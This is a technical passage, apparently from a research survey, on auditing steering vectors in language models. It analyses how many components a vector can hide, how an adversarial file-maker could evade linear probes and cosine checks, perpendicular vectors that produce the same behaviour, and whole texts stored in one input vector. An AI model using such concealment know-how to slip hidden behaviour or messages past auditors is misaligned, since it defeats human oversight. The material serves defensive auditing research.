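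Vompa compared the theory with simulations of 40,000 trials per setting, in 64 to 512 dimensions. As failures became rare, the observed failure rate approached the rate predicted by treating the interference as normally distributed. The theorem allows for noise in the vector if the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log m) as the dictionary size m grows. The main weakness is the assumption that directions are uniformly random, since Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative.

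### Decoders that solve an optimisation problem

A linear readout treats each candidate component separately. A decoder can do better by looking for a small set of components that combine to approximate the whole vector. This is a problem in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover long lists of mostly zero values from a few measurements.

Its central result, as Garg and colleagues state it, is that some dictionaries with d on the order of k log(m/k) allow exact recovery of every combination of k components. The decoder chooses the set of coefficients that reproduces y and has the smallest sum of absolute values. This is a standard optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.

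The proof depends on restricted isometry, a property Candès and Tao (2005) define in *Decoding by Linear Programming*. A dictionary has this property if any combination of a few of its directions has nearly the length it would have if those directions were perpendicular. Two different combinations of k components then cannot give the same vector. If they did, their difference would be a zero-length combination of at most 2k components, which restricted isometry rules out.

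We still need to show that the decoder finds the right combination. Suppose a second set of coefficients also reproduced y and had an equal or smaller sum of absolute values. The difference between the two sets would produce the zero vector. Any weight the second set placed on absent components would require at least as large a reduction on the k true ones, so at least half of the difference would fall on those k. Strong enough restricted isometry prevents such a concentrated combination from summing to zero. *Mathematics of Data Science* calls the absence of such combinations the null space property.

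Random dictionaries satisfy restricted isometry with high probability once d is on the order of k log(m/k). This is enough because the chance that random directions badly distort lengths for any one set of k components falls exponentially with d, and the logarithm of the number of such sets is also on the order of k log(m/k). *Measurement Complexity of Quantum Compressed Sensing* (2026) shows that if each coordinate conveys only a limited amount of information, even identifying which k components are present takes on the order of k log(m/k) coordinates, so a different decoder could not improve much on this.

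Donoho and Tanner (2005) worked out the constants for large random dictionaries in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*. Recovering nearly all combinations takes about 2k ln(m/d) dimensions. Recovering every combination takes about 2.718 times as many, though the logarithm is slightly smaller. They also point out that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to determine any combination uniquely, although finding it may require searching all possible sets.

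These results give very different answers for the same vector of 4,096 numbers and the same dictionary of a million random directions:

| Method of reading | Combinations covered | Readable components |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout, error below 0.5 | Every one | 4 |
| Linear readout, error below 0.5 | A fixed one, with 99% probability | 26 |
| Smallest sum of absolute values | Every one | Up to about 150 |
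| Smallest sum of absolute values | Nearly all | About 370 |
| Exhaustive search | Every one | 2,047 |

The figure of 4 is the guaranteed minimum for the random construction, so the true number may be higher. The figure of 150 comes from a formula that overestimates at finite sizes. The last three rows assume a vector with no noise or rounding, and the exhaustive search would need far more computation than any computer can do.

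A simpler decoder, matching pursuit, finds the component with the strongest reading, subtracts it and reads again. The vector from the discussion of the squared-cosine budget has a cosine of 0.9 with its declared direction and 0.1 with each of nineteen others. If an auditor compares it with a million random candidates, the cosine with an absent candidate is typically 1/64 in absolute value. About 1,400 absent candidates would have an absolute cosine above 0.05, and these false alarms would greatly outnumber the nineteen real components.

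Subtracting the declared component leaves a remainder of length 0.44, which reduces the typical false reading to 0.44/64, or about 0.007. An auditor using a threshold of 0.05, more than seven times the typical error, would almost certainly find all nineteen small components with no false alarms. The right dictionary therefore lets an auditor tell small components from noise, which the norm and cosine alone do not.

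Such dictionaries usually come from sparse autoencoders. Vompa notes that a standard sparse autoencoder computes its features with one linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, so it has the same limits as a linear readout. In a test on Qwen3 4B, replacing the hidden states at one layer with a standard autoencoder's reconstructions increased the model's prediction loss by 0.100. An autoencoder that used 32 steps of matching pursuit increased it by 0.041. Another iterative method, which adjusts all the coefficients together, increased it by 0.098 to 0.132, so repeated steps alone do not help. Vompa attributes the difference to the fact that a few coefficients in language models are much larger than the rest, and matching pursuit removes those first.

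### When someone chooses the combination

A developer who monitors a model with linear probes mostly sees combinations of components that arise from ordinary text, so the typical-case bound is the relevant one if the directions are close enough to random. That bound may not hold for an auditor examining a file from a stranger, because the file's maker may have studied the dictionary before choosing the components. That would violate the assumption in Vompa's theorem that the choice does not depend on the directions.

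In a random dictionary of a million directions, the ten that overlap most with a given target have cosines of about ±0.07 with it. If all ten are present at full strength, with signs that make their contributions add up, a linear readout for the target is off by about 0.72, compared with about 0.05 for ten components chosen without regard to the target. An error that large could make an absent target appear present, or reduce the reading for a target at full strength to 0.28.

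The optimisation decoder is much less vulnerable. Donoho and Tanner discuss the related problem of correcting errors in a transmitted message, and they allow "a malicious opponent" who knows the code and the message to choose the errors. Protecting against every error pattern reduces the number of correctable errors by a factor of about 2.7 in their limit. The example above has eleven components, far fewer than the roughly 150 that the decoder can recover whatever the combination. So an auditor who suspects deliberate concealment has good reason to solve the optimisation problem instead of relying on separate probes, at least when the file's components are in the dictionary.

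That condition matters because the maker of a file can use directions that the auditor's dictionary lacks, and none of these theorems covers that case. Real dictionaries are also less favourable than random ones. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the layers of one model. They calculated how many active features it takes before no linear rule with a threshold can reliably detect at least one feature. Every released matrix reached that point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than a random matrix of the same shape.

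In the released dictionaries, some directions are much harder to separate from the rest than others. This unevenness seems to reflect what the models have learned, because it almost disappeared in all ten pairs of layers that Borobia and colleagues tested when they trained autoencoders the same way on a model with random weights. Their result concerns the worst feature under the worst coefficients, so most features may remain readable when many more components are added.

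### How many bits a choice of components conveys

Someone who knows the dictionary can treat the choice of components as a message. There are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose 10 components from a million, so the choice conveys log₂ of that number, or about 178 bits, equivalent to about 22 characters of plain text. This is less than 0.3 percent of the vector's 65,536 bits. A reader needs the dictionary to decode the message, but the dictionary is not in the file and would take up about 8 GB at 16 bits per number.

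Larger combinations carry more information. The choice of 26 components, the most a linear decoder can read back from a typical combination, carries about 430 bits. The choice of 370 components, near the limit of the optimisation decoder, carries about 4,700 bits, or 1.2 bits per dimension.

Older research reached similar figures with a different method. In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) stored a sequence of symbols as a sum of random vectors. They transformed each vector according to the symbol's position, then read each position by choosing the symbol with the largest inner product. The accuracy depends on the number of possible symbols and on √(N/M), where N is the number of dimensions and M is the length of the sequence. For long sequences, it does not depend on the distribution of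 the random numbers. Training a network to choose better vectors did not improve on random ones.

Frady and colleagues defined capacity as the most information the retrieved sequence can give about the original, divided by the number of dimensions. It was nearly 0.4 bits per dimension with 27 distinct symbols and rose slightly above 0.5 with many, which is just over 2,048 bits at 4,096 dimensions. But at this maximum, the vector holds so many symbols that the reader gets a substantial share of them wrong. For nearly error-free reading with 27 distinct symbols, their approximations give at most 0.27 bits per dimension, or about 1,100 bits at the same size.

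The limit of half a bit came from the simple method of reading. *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues, 2023) compared ten decoders on 500-dimensional vectors. The best combined an optimisation method from compressed sensing with subtracting components one by one as it identified them.

| Possible symbols | Earlier record, bits per dimension | Best decoder in 2023 |
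|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.26 |

Achieving the improvement took several orders of magnitude more computation than running the simplest decoder. When the vector had strong noise or very coarse rounding, simple methods did as well or better.

Noise sets a general limit of its own. Barron and Joseph (2010), in *Toward Fast Reliable Communication at Rates Near Capacity with Gaussian Noise*, studied messages encoded, as here, by the choice of which dictionary vectors to add together. If P is the average square of the signal's coordinates and σ² is the variance of the noise in each, no method can reliably convey more than

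½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits per dimension

Barron and Joseph gave a practical decoder that works at any rate below this limit. *Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size* (2010) proves that a decoder that chooses the combination closest to the received vector also works at any rate below the limit.

An auditor with the file sees almost no noise except rounding error. For the layers that respond to the vector in the running model, the original hidden state acts as noise. If the steering vector is 15 percent as long as the hidden state, as in Pan and colleagues' experiments, P/σ² is 0.0225. The formula then gives 0.016 bits per dimension, or about 66 bits in total, which is less than the 178 needed to identify ten components out of a million. The real limit may be higher, because hidden states vary mostly along fewer directions than random noise does, and because the steering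 vector is the same at every token, so the layers can combine information from several tokens. Even so, recovering the components is much easier from the file than from inside the running model.

### Readable components and changes in behaviour

All of these results concern reading components back from a vector. Shi and colleagues list seven meanings of capacity, and none of them counts how many components of a vector can change what a model does. They also warn against inferring that a model uses a feature because it can be read, or the reverse. A layer can use a feature without recovering its value accurately, and an observer may be able to read a feature that the model never uses. Showing that a model uses a feature requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output.

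The model's own readout is limited too. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer can apply only as many linear readouts to the hidden state as it has neurons. A next layer with 16,384 neurons cannot have a separate readout for each of a million candidates, so most of them could affect it only through mixtures. Computing new features from stored ones also takes more width than storing them. Several layers together might do more. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can perform iterative decoding of the kind used in compressed sensing, but the extent to which trained models do this is unknown.

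Doubling a steering vector changes its effect on the model's behaviour but not what an auditor can read from the file, because it doubles both the components and the interference between them. Suppose again that the hidden state has length 100 and the steering vector has length 15. Ten equal, perpendicular components would each push the state by 4.7. With 370 components, which an auditor with the right dictionary could still expect to identify, each push would be only 0.8. A random hidden state of length 100 typically has a projection of 1.6 on any given direction, so a push of 0.8 would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation at any one token.

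## Changes to a steering vector that leave tested behaviour the same

A component of a steering vector can leave behaviour unchanged either because it is too short or because the model's output does not respond to its direction. In the second case, two vectors could differ greatly and still produce the same behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that the output does not respond to most directions in a model's hidden state. A direction that has no effect on the tested inputs can carry hidden behaviour only if it affects the output on other inputs.

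### The sensitivity matrix and its null space

To choose the next token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Suppose we change one coordinate of the hidden state very slightly and record how far each logit moves per unit of change. Repeating this for all d coordinates fills a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate. This table is the sensitivity matrix, or Jacobian. We write it J(x) because it depends on the input x. For a small multiplier α, adding αv to the hidden state changes the logits by approximately

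α J(x)v

The error of this first-order approximation grows with α². The null space of J(x) contains every vector v₀ for which J(x)v₀ = 0. Adding any multiple β of such a vector to v makes no first-order difference to the output:

J(x)(v + βv₀) = J(x)v

If a hidden state has three numbers and the model's output depends only on the first two, the steering vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) have exactly the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.04.

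The null space has d − r dimensions, where r is the rank of J(x). Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof works whenever r is below d, but the shape of J(x) allows full rank (r = d), since a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens gives the matrix far more rows than columns. Many models rescale the final hidden state to a standard length before computing the logits, which makes one direction null for each input, but that direction changes with the input. Any larger null space has to be found by measurement.

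A vector that has no effect on many prompts must be in the null space of J(x) for all of them, so each new prompt can shrink the set of candidates but not enlarge it. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the set does not shrink in practice because all prompts depend on the same few directions. They illustrate this with a diagram but do not measure it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, computed 768 exact Jacobians in each of four models, from the middle layer to the last layer one token later. The average Jacobian was quite different from the individual ones, so a model's sensitivities depend on context.

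### Adding random perpendicular vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they extracted a mean-difference vector v from 50 pairs of prompts at each model's middle layer. They drew random vectors of length 1 perpendicular to v. They steered each model with v alone and with v plus one of the random vectors, and used existing text classifiers to score the answers to 100 new prompts.

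They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, values below 0.2 count as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was between 0.06 and 0.19. Two sets of 100 independent scores from the same distribution would differ by about 0.11 on average, so these values are close to what we would expect if the addition had no effect. The scores also stayed close together as α rose from 0 to 3.

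Other tests gave larger differences. With 50 random vectors per trait, the average Cohen's d exceeded 0.2 for politeness in Llama and for sentiment in both models, with a maximum of 0.29. In a comparison of different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifier scores for these traits. But d already divides by the spread of the scores, so a wider spread alone would not raise it.

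The additions may also have been very small compared with v. Venkatesh and Kurapath average the raw differences between hidden states without rescaling the result, and they do not report its length. If v had length 15, as in the earlier examples, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would produce a vector whose cosine with v is 0.998. Small effects would then be unsurprising, even if the model were very sensitive to the added direction.

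### The claim that most of the space is null

Venkatesh and Kurapath put the null space at 86 to 94 percent of all dimensions. They based this figure on hidden states recorded on 200 prompts, not on J. They counted the directions along which the states varied by more than a fixed threshold, which came to 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen, and treated the rest as null.

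The number of prompts alone nearly guarantees such a result, because 200 points can differ along at most 199 directions, just as two points differ along only one. With one hidden state per prompt, at least 95 percent of dimensions would count as null in any model with as many dimensions as Llama, and at least 90 percent in any with as many as Qwen. The paper's percentages also do not match its counts. If 57 of 4,096 directions are active, 98.6 percent are null, but the paper gives 94.3 percent, which would be correct for 57 of 1,000.

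A more basic problem is that the spread of hidden states does not measure how sensitive the output is to them. Ordinary text may rarely move the hidden state along a direction that strongly affects the output. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction can stand out in the average Jacobian while accounting for an arbitrarily small share of the variation in hidden states. In their two-direction example, they shrink the variation along the influential direction towards zero without changing the Jacobians.

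This also seems to happen in real models. Ostrow and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that found that directions derived from an average Jacobian never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in hidden states. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether their low-variance directions match the null space of J.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured how sensitive the hidden state leaving each layer of Llama 3.1 8B is to small changes in the hidden state entering it. In layers 5 to 19, a change in the direction a layer was most sensitive to typically had 100 to 1,000 times as much effect as an equal change in the direction it was least sensitive to. Changes in the least sensitive direction still had some effect, so these layers had no exact null space.

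Sensitivity concentrates in a few directions over many layers. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the matrices for all the layers and found that the product had an effective rank of 6.7. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar steady loss of dimensions through the layers, using a method that holds the model's nonlinear parts fixed.

A matrix with a low effective rank can still transmit every direction, because Fernando and Guitchounts's measure gives most weight to the directions that the matrix stretches furthest. For example, a matrix that stretched one direction by a factor of 100 and left the other 4,095 unchanged would have an effective rank of about 20. Their calculation also omits any effect that reaches the output through other tokens, because they processed each token in isolation and multiplied averages over 1,000 texts.

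### How far a perpendicular vector moves the logits

Venkatesh and Kurapath also ran a test that uses no classifiers and avoids the question of length. They added a random perpendicular vector as long as v and measured how far the next-token logits moved. They then replaced v with a random vector of the same length and measured the distance between the two sets of logits. The last column of the table below is a prediction, which is explained afterwards.

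| Model and trait | Shift from adding v | Further shift from the perpendicular vector | Distance between v and random vector | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, formality | 119 | 64 | 137 | 135 |
| Llama, sentiment | 88 | 62 | 101 | 107 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206 | 121 | 227 | 239 |
| Llama, politeness | 117 | 99 | 144 | 153 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 120 | 85 | 128 | 147 |
| Qwen, formality | 44 | 41 | 58 | 60 |
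| Qwen, sentiment | 68 | 63 | 86 | 92 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113 | 118 | 166 | 164 |
| Qwen, politeness | 53 | 53 | 73 | 75 |
| Qwen, agreeableness | 76 | 65 | 97 | 100 |

The perpendicular vector moved the logits 85 to 105 percent as far as v did in Qwen and 54 to 84 percent as far in Llama, so these directions are not even approximately null.

Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion because adding a perpendicular vector always moved the logits less than replacing v with a random one, by 27 to 53 percent. But replacing v also removes the effect of v itself. If the effects of v and the random vector are perpendicular, the distance between them follows from Pythagoras' theorem:

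√(shift from v² + shift from the random vector²)

The last column uses this formula, with the shift from the perpendicular vector in place of the shift from the random one. The calculated distance is within 7 percent of the measured distance in nine of the ten cases and within 15 percent in the other. If a model responded equally to every direction, the ratio of the two distances would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. Qwen's ratios are between 0.67 and 0.73. The result therefore does not require a null space.

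### Directions that a test misses

A large change in the logits can leave a formality score unchanged because the score is only one number. To first order, a steering vector changes the score by the inner product of the vector and the score's gradient. In a model with d = 4,096, any vector in the 4,095-dimensional subspace perpendicular to the gradient therefore leaves the score the same to first order, even if J has full rank.

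Adding more tests only slowly reduces the number of directions in which a steering vector can change without affecting the scores. Five traits measured on 100 prompts each give 500 scores, whose gradients span at most 500 of the 4,096 dimensions. A small push in any of the remaining 3,596 or more dimensions changes none of the scores, but it may still change the answer's language or subject, or the response to a prompt outside the test set. The null space of a test can therefore be very large even if the model's is tiny.

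Equal scores also mean little if the original vector had no effect on them. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, and plot scores at several steering strengths. However, none of the values of d they report compares a steered model with the unsteered one, because each compares two steered versions.

Another of their results suggests that some vectors steered weakly. They compared each mean-difference vector with the first principal component of the same hidden states, the direction along which the states vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d never exceeded about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was 0.19.

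If these two vectors were equally long and only the push along the mean-difference direction affected sentiment, the principal component would lower the score by about half as much as the mean-difference vector raised it. A gap of 0.19 would then mean that the mean-difference vector raised sentiment by only about 0.12 standard deviations. Other parts of the principal component could have offset its negative push, but weak steering is a simpler explanation for the small gap. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the extraction method gives no reason to expect a push towards positive sentiment.

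Comparing v, −v and no steering would help settle this. If v clearly raised a trait and −v clearly lowered it, it would be much more informative to find that adding a long vector perpendicular to v had no effect.

### When an unnoticed component matters

If a component is in the null space of J(x) for every input, and the push is small enough for the first-order approximation to hold, the model behaves as it would without the component. The component can still lower the vector's cosine with a reference, use up most of the squared-cosine budget and even store a message for someone who reads the file. An auditor who finds a long unexplained remainder therefore knows only that it could contain an undeclared effect. A component that is in the null space on the tested inputs can affect behaviour only if J is different on other inputs, the push leaves the linear range, or someone changes the model's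 weights to respond to it.

The main concern is probably that inputs differ. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that the same steering vector made a concept appear at very different strengths on different prompts. For each prompt, they computed the difference between its hidden state and that of a version asking for the concept. Prompts with similar differences did not need similar steering strengths (the correlation was only −0.034). A component with no effect on 100 test prompts could therefore have a strong effect on another, even one that looks similar by this measure.

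Averaging J over many inputs does not solve the problem. In Ostrow and colleagues' two-direction example, one direction has a strong effect on every input, but the sign of the effect depends on the context. The effects cancel in the average, so the direction appears null. To detect it, an auditor would have to examine each input's matrix separately or average the squares of the matrices.

J may not predict the effect of a large push. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved hidden states after the first layer from one prompt's state to another's. The output barely changed within large regions, then changed sharply at their boundaries. These boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. Inside such a region, a direction would appear from J to have almost no effect, but a longer push in the same direction could cross a boundary.

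In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the hidden state towards a chosen direction at an early layer of six models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the hidden state's length fixed and measured the change near the output. Small rotations had little effect, and larger ones had much more. Sensitivity varied between directions by a factor of up to about 70 on one measure.

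They also compared pure directions with mixtures. If two feature directions each need a push of the same size to change the output by a given amount, the fitted curve for Gemma 2 9B implies that an even mixture of the two needs a push about 6 percent larger. For random directions, the increase is less than 1 percent. Combining a declared and an undeclared feature therefore weakens the response slightly, but not enough to make the undeclared feature safe to ignore. A declared component could also bring the hidden state close to a boundary that a small undeclared component then pushes it across, although this experiment did not test for that.

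Gao and colleagues tested perpendicular components more directly, in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. For each prompt, they split a steering vector into a part along that prompt's difference vector and a perpendicular part. They shrank the perpendicular part to zero in 25 steps and recorded when the concept appeared and when the text became invalid.

The part of the vector perpendicular to the reference still affected the output. With more of it present, the concept appeared at lower steering strengths, but the text also broke down sooner. Some of this may reflect the vector's greater total length. The perpendicular part may also have contained more of the concept, since it was not random but the remainder of a vector extracted for that concept.

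### More than 800 perpendicular vectors for writing code

Perpendicular vectors can also produce the same behaviour when each is used alone. In a 2024 experiment, more than 800 mutually perpendicular steering vectors each made Qwen1.5 1.8B Chat write code, even though the model's hidden states have only 2,048 dimensions.

The first vector came from MELBO, a method by Mack and Turner that searches for a fixed-length vector that, when added at one layer, changes a later layer's activations as much as possible. This vector made the model answer in Python when added at layer 8 with a length of 7. The experimenter then used a single prompt to train a new vector to reproduce the first vector's effect on the average hidden state at layer 16. After every training step, the procedure made the new vector orthogonal to the original and to all the vectors found so far.

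Most of the vectors produced Python, and a few produced other programming languages. Their effects extended to prompts not used in training. The results became less reliable after about 800 vectors, and after about 1,000 most no longer produced code. The same procedure found several hundred vectors for other behaviours, such as answering as if from an alien species.

The new vectors had a length of about 20, almost three times that of the original. When the experimenter scaled several of them down to a length of 7, they had no visible effect. The original vector had much more effect for its length than any of its replacements, which makes the finding less strange than it first appears.

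### A shared direction or converging layers

Readers of the experiment suggested that all the vectors might share a small component along one true direction for code, u. Because the vectors are perpendicular to each other, their squared cosines with u sum to at most 1. If 800 vectors share the component equally, each can have a cosine with u of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035.

Even with a cosine this small, a vector of length 20 pushes the hidden state by 0.7 along u. Two easy tests could check whether that push alone causes the behaviour. If it does, a vector of length 0.7 pointing exactly along u, only a tenth as long as the MELBO vector, would also make the model write code. Random vectors of length 20 should sometimes work too, since about 5 percent of random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a cosine above 0.035 with u.

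The experimenter did test averages of the vectors. The average of 20 vectors has a projection on u equal to the mean of their projections, so it should produce code if only that projection matters. Instead, the model refused the request as usual. One reader pointed out that averaging 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 gives a vector of length about 4.5, shorter than the scaled-down vectors that had already failed. When the experimenter scaled the averages back up, they produced code again. The total length therefore matters as well as the component along u, which a purely linear explanation cannot account for.

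Another proposed explanation is that layers 9 to 16 map perpendicular inputs to nearly the same place. When a reader steered the model with different code vectors on an unrelated question about feeding a cat, the hidden states at layer 16 were very similar to one another. Random vectors produced much less similar states. This confirms that the code vectors have similar effects on a new prompt, but it does not explain why.

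This explanation differs from the shared-direction explanation only if the layers respond nonlinearly, as the failed averages suggest. A linear map can send several vectors to the same nonzero output only if they have the same component orthogonal to its null space. If the layers were linear, that component would be the shared direction, and the limit of 0.035 would apply to it.

The experimenter also suggested that the model might represent common features such as code many times over, so that it can use whichever copy interferes least with other active features. This predicts fewer vectors for rarer behaviours, but the alien persona seemed to have about as many as code. The experimenter's other idea was that the optimisation might have found unnatural vectors that exploit the model's weaknesses. Checking whether the vectors appear in the hidden states when the model writes code without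 steering would help to test this.

A clearer test of the shared direction u would start from a mean-difference vector for code. The squared cosines between u and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors can add up to at most 1. If the mean-difference vector had a cosine of 0.9 with u, it would account for 0.81 of that total, and the remaining 0.19 would leave room for only about 150 more vectors with a cosine of 0.035. Finding 800 would be strong evidence against a single direction. Another test would remove the component along the estimated u from every vector. If the remainders, scaled to the same length as the original vectors, still made the model write code, the shared component could not be the cause.

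Later work makes a combination of the two explanations plausible. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that small pushes have little effect, which could explain why the vectors stopped working when shortened. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the part of a vector perpendicular to a concept's main direction can help the concept appear. A small shared component might therefore make the model output code, while the rest of the vector adds the length needed to leave the stable region. This is a conjecture, because neither study repeated the search for perpendicular vectors.

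The experiment weakens a common audit check, because a file's vector can have a cosine of zero with a known vector for some behaviour and still produce that behaviour. Checking the vector's length helps somewhat, since the alternatives in this model had to be nearly three times as long as the original. But to rule out the behaviour, an auditor would still have to run the model with the vector at the strengths people are likely to use.

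## Whole texts stored in a single input vector

The steering vectors discussed so far push a model towards a general behaviour, such as formality or writing code. A vector can also make a model write one particular text, word for word. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) measured how long that text can be. The vector in this study is an input that the model processes like a token at the start of the context, rather than a steering vector.

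### Fitting a vector to a text

A token's hidden state before the first layer is called its embedding. Kuratov and colleagues placed one trainable embedding, m, in front of a text of N tokens and kept the model's weights frozen. Starting from random numbers, an optimiser adjusted m to reduce

H = −Σ log₂ P(tᵢ | m, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

P is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token tᵢ, so H is the number of bits still needed to specify the text given the model's predictions. Each text needed its own vector, which was optimised for up to 5,000 steps. This took between a dozen seconds and 20 minutes on one GPU.

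They tested the vectors by teacher forcing, in which the model receives the vector and the correct text up to some point, then predicts the next token. They counted a length as achieved if more than 99 percent of these predictions were right. They used 50 book passages at each length in a fixed series.

Some correct predictions come from the model's knowledge of English, not from the vector. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also computed the information gain, which is H without the vector minus H with it.

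### How much text fits

| Model | Numbers in vector | Book text, tokens | Random words, tokens | Information gain, book text (bits) | Information gain, random words (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

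Vector size alone does not explain these results. Pythia 1.4B and Llama 3.2 1B both use vectors of 2,048 numbers, but Llama reproduced more than three times as much book text. Pythia 2.8B, whose vector has 2,560 numbers, reproduced only 128 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better training lets a model use more of the vector's capacity.

In the Llama models, the vector held fewer tokens of random words than of book text, but the information gain was about the same. The vector supplies a roughly fixed number of bits, and random words use more bits per token because the model cannot predict them. If a text's cross-entropy (H) without the vector was below a threshold specific to the model, the model reproduced the text perfectly with the vector. For longer or harder texts, the vector reduced H by a roughly constant amount. Familiarity with the text made little difference, as Llama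 3.1 8B also reached 1,568 tokens on fan fiction published after its release.

The input vector for Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 numbers, which store 32,768 bits at 16 bits each. Choosing one token from Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 takes up to 16.97 bits, so the vector could specify at most about 1,931 arbitrary tokens. On book text, it added 426 correct predictions, or 22 percent of that limit. The larger vector for Llama 3.1 8B added 1,094 out of a possible 3,862, or 28 percent.

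Those percentages are overestimates, because a token of ordinary text needs far fewer than 17 bits. The information gain on book text was 6.5 percent of the vector's size in bits for the smaller model and 7.4 percent for the larger one. The larger model's gain of 4,866 bits is close to the roughly 4,700 bits that the largest readable choice of dictionary components conveys, although the two decoding methods have little in common. The method doesn't save disk space, because the vector takes up about a quarter more space than the plain text.

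Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector. With 32 vectors, Pythia 160M reproduced 2,016 tokens, nearly filling its context window.

*Memory Tokens* (2025) reports that one trained embedding makes frozen GPT-2 and Llama 3 models reproduce texts in English and Spanish. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) shows that a frozen model can output many tokens from learned input vectors in a single pass. None of these output tokens is fed back as input, so the model cannot be using each one to predict the next.

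### A stricter test of reproduction

Teacher forcing hides mistakes that matter when the model writes on its own. An error rate of 1 percent allows 15 wrong tokens in 1,568, and a single early error can make everything after it wrong. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that the errors cluster at the first two tokens. When vectors for Llama 3.1 8B reached 99.1 percent accuracy under teacher forcing, the model's own writing matched only 0.4 percent of the text. In another comparison, vectors with 99.96 percent accuracy gave an average match of 40 percent. The match varied so widely between passages that the model must have reproduced some almost whole and others hardly at all.

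Tarasov and colleagues instead began by optimising a vector for only the first token. Each time the model predicted the whole target correctly, they added a token and continued from the current vector. They stopped when the optimiser could no longer reach perfect accuracy within its step limit. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1,438 tokens over 50 book passages, with a standard deviation of 380.

The paper's main results also give 100 percent accuracy when the model writes on its own, but an appendix reports only 68.5 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The optimiser stops as soon as the correct token scores slightly higher than the next best. When the model writes on its own, the computer adds the same numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding differences can change which token scores highest.

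Requiring a lead of 2 in the model's scores raised the match to 97 percent and lowered the average length to 1,251 tokens. With a lead of 1 and a training loss that concentrated on the weakest tokens, the match was 100 percent and the length 700 tokens. Tarasov and colleagues prefer to use the same arithmetic for writing as for training, which should not reduce the length, but someone who shares a vector cannot control how others run it.

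The figure of 1,568 tokens is therefore how much text a vector can specify while the tester keeps supplying the correct text. A better estimate of how much Llama 3.1 8B can dependably write out by itself is 700 to 1,250 tokens, which is still several pages of a paperback.

A nearly full vector also tolerates little change. Tarasov and colleagues varied the vector within a two-dimensional slice and measured the area where accuracy stayed above 90 percent. In all four models they tested, this area shrank roughly a hundredfold as the text grew to its maximum length. Adding a component for another behaviour would probably damage a long stored text unless the optimiser fitted both together.

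Very different vectors can store the same text. When Kuratov and colleagues fitted several vectors to one 64-token text from different random starts, the vectors were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. The average of two such vectors did not reliably reproduce the text, because errors appeared along every line the researchers examined between pairs of vectors. As with the perpendicular code vectors, comparing the file with a known vector would therefore not reveal the text, but running the model with the vector as its only input would reveal it, at least for vectors made this way.

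### Damage to other abilities

Tarasov and colleagues also tested whether a model could still perform other tasks with a crammed vector in its input. They used HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most likely continuation of a short passage, and ARC-Easy, where it answers school science questions. For each item, they fitted a vector to the passage or question and put it before the text itself. Accuracy fell by about 20 points, even though the vector only repeated information already in the text.

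| Test of Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy without vector | Accuracy with vector |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.9% | 40.8% |
| ARC-Easy | 63.5% | 43.3% |
| MMLU, vector stores the worked examples | 63.2% | 48.1% |
| MMLU, vector stores the examples and the question | 63.2% | 0% |
| MMLU, random vector | 63.2% | 62.7% |

In the MMLU tests, the model had to write its answer. When the vector stored both the worked examples and the question, the model gave no answer that the scoring program could read. A random vector did almost no harm, so the damage came from optimising the vector, not merely from an unfamiliar input.

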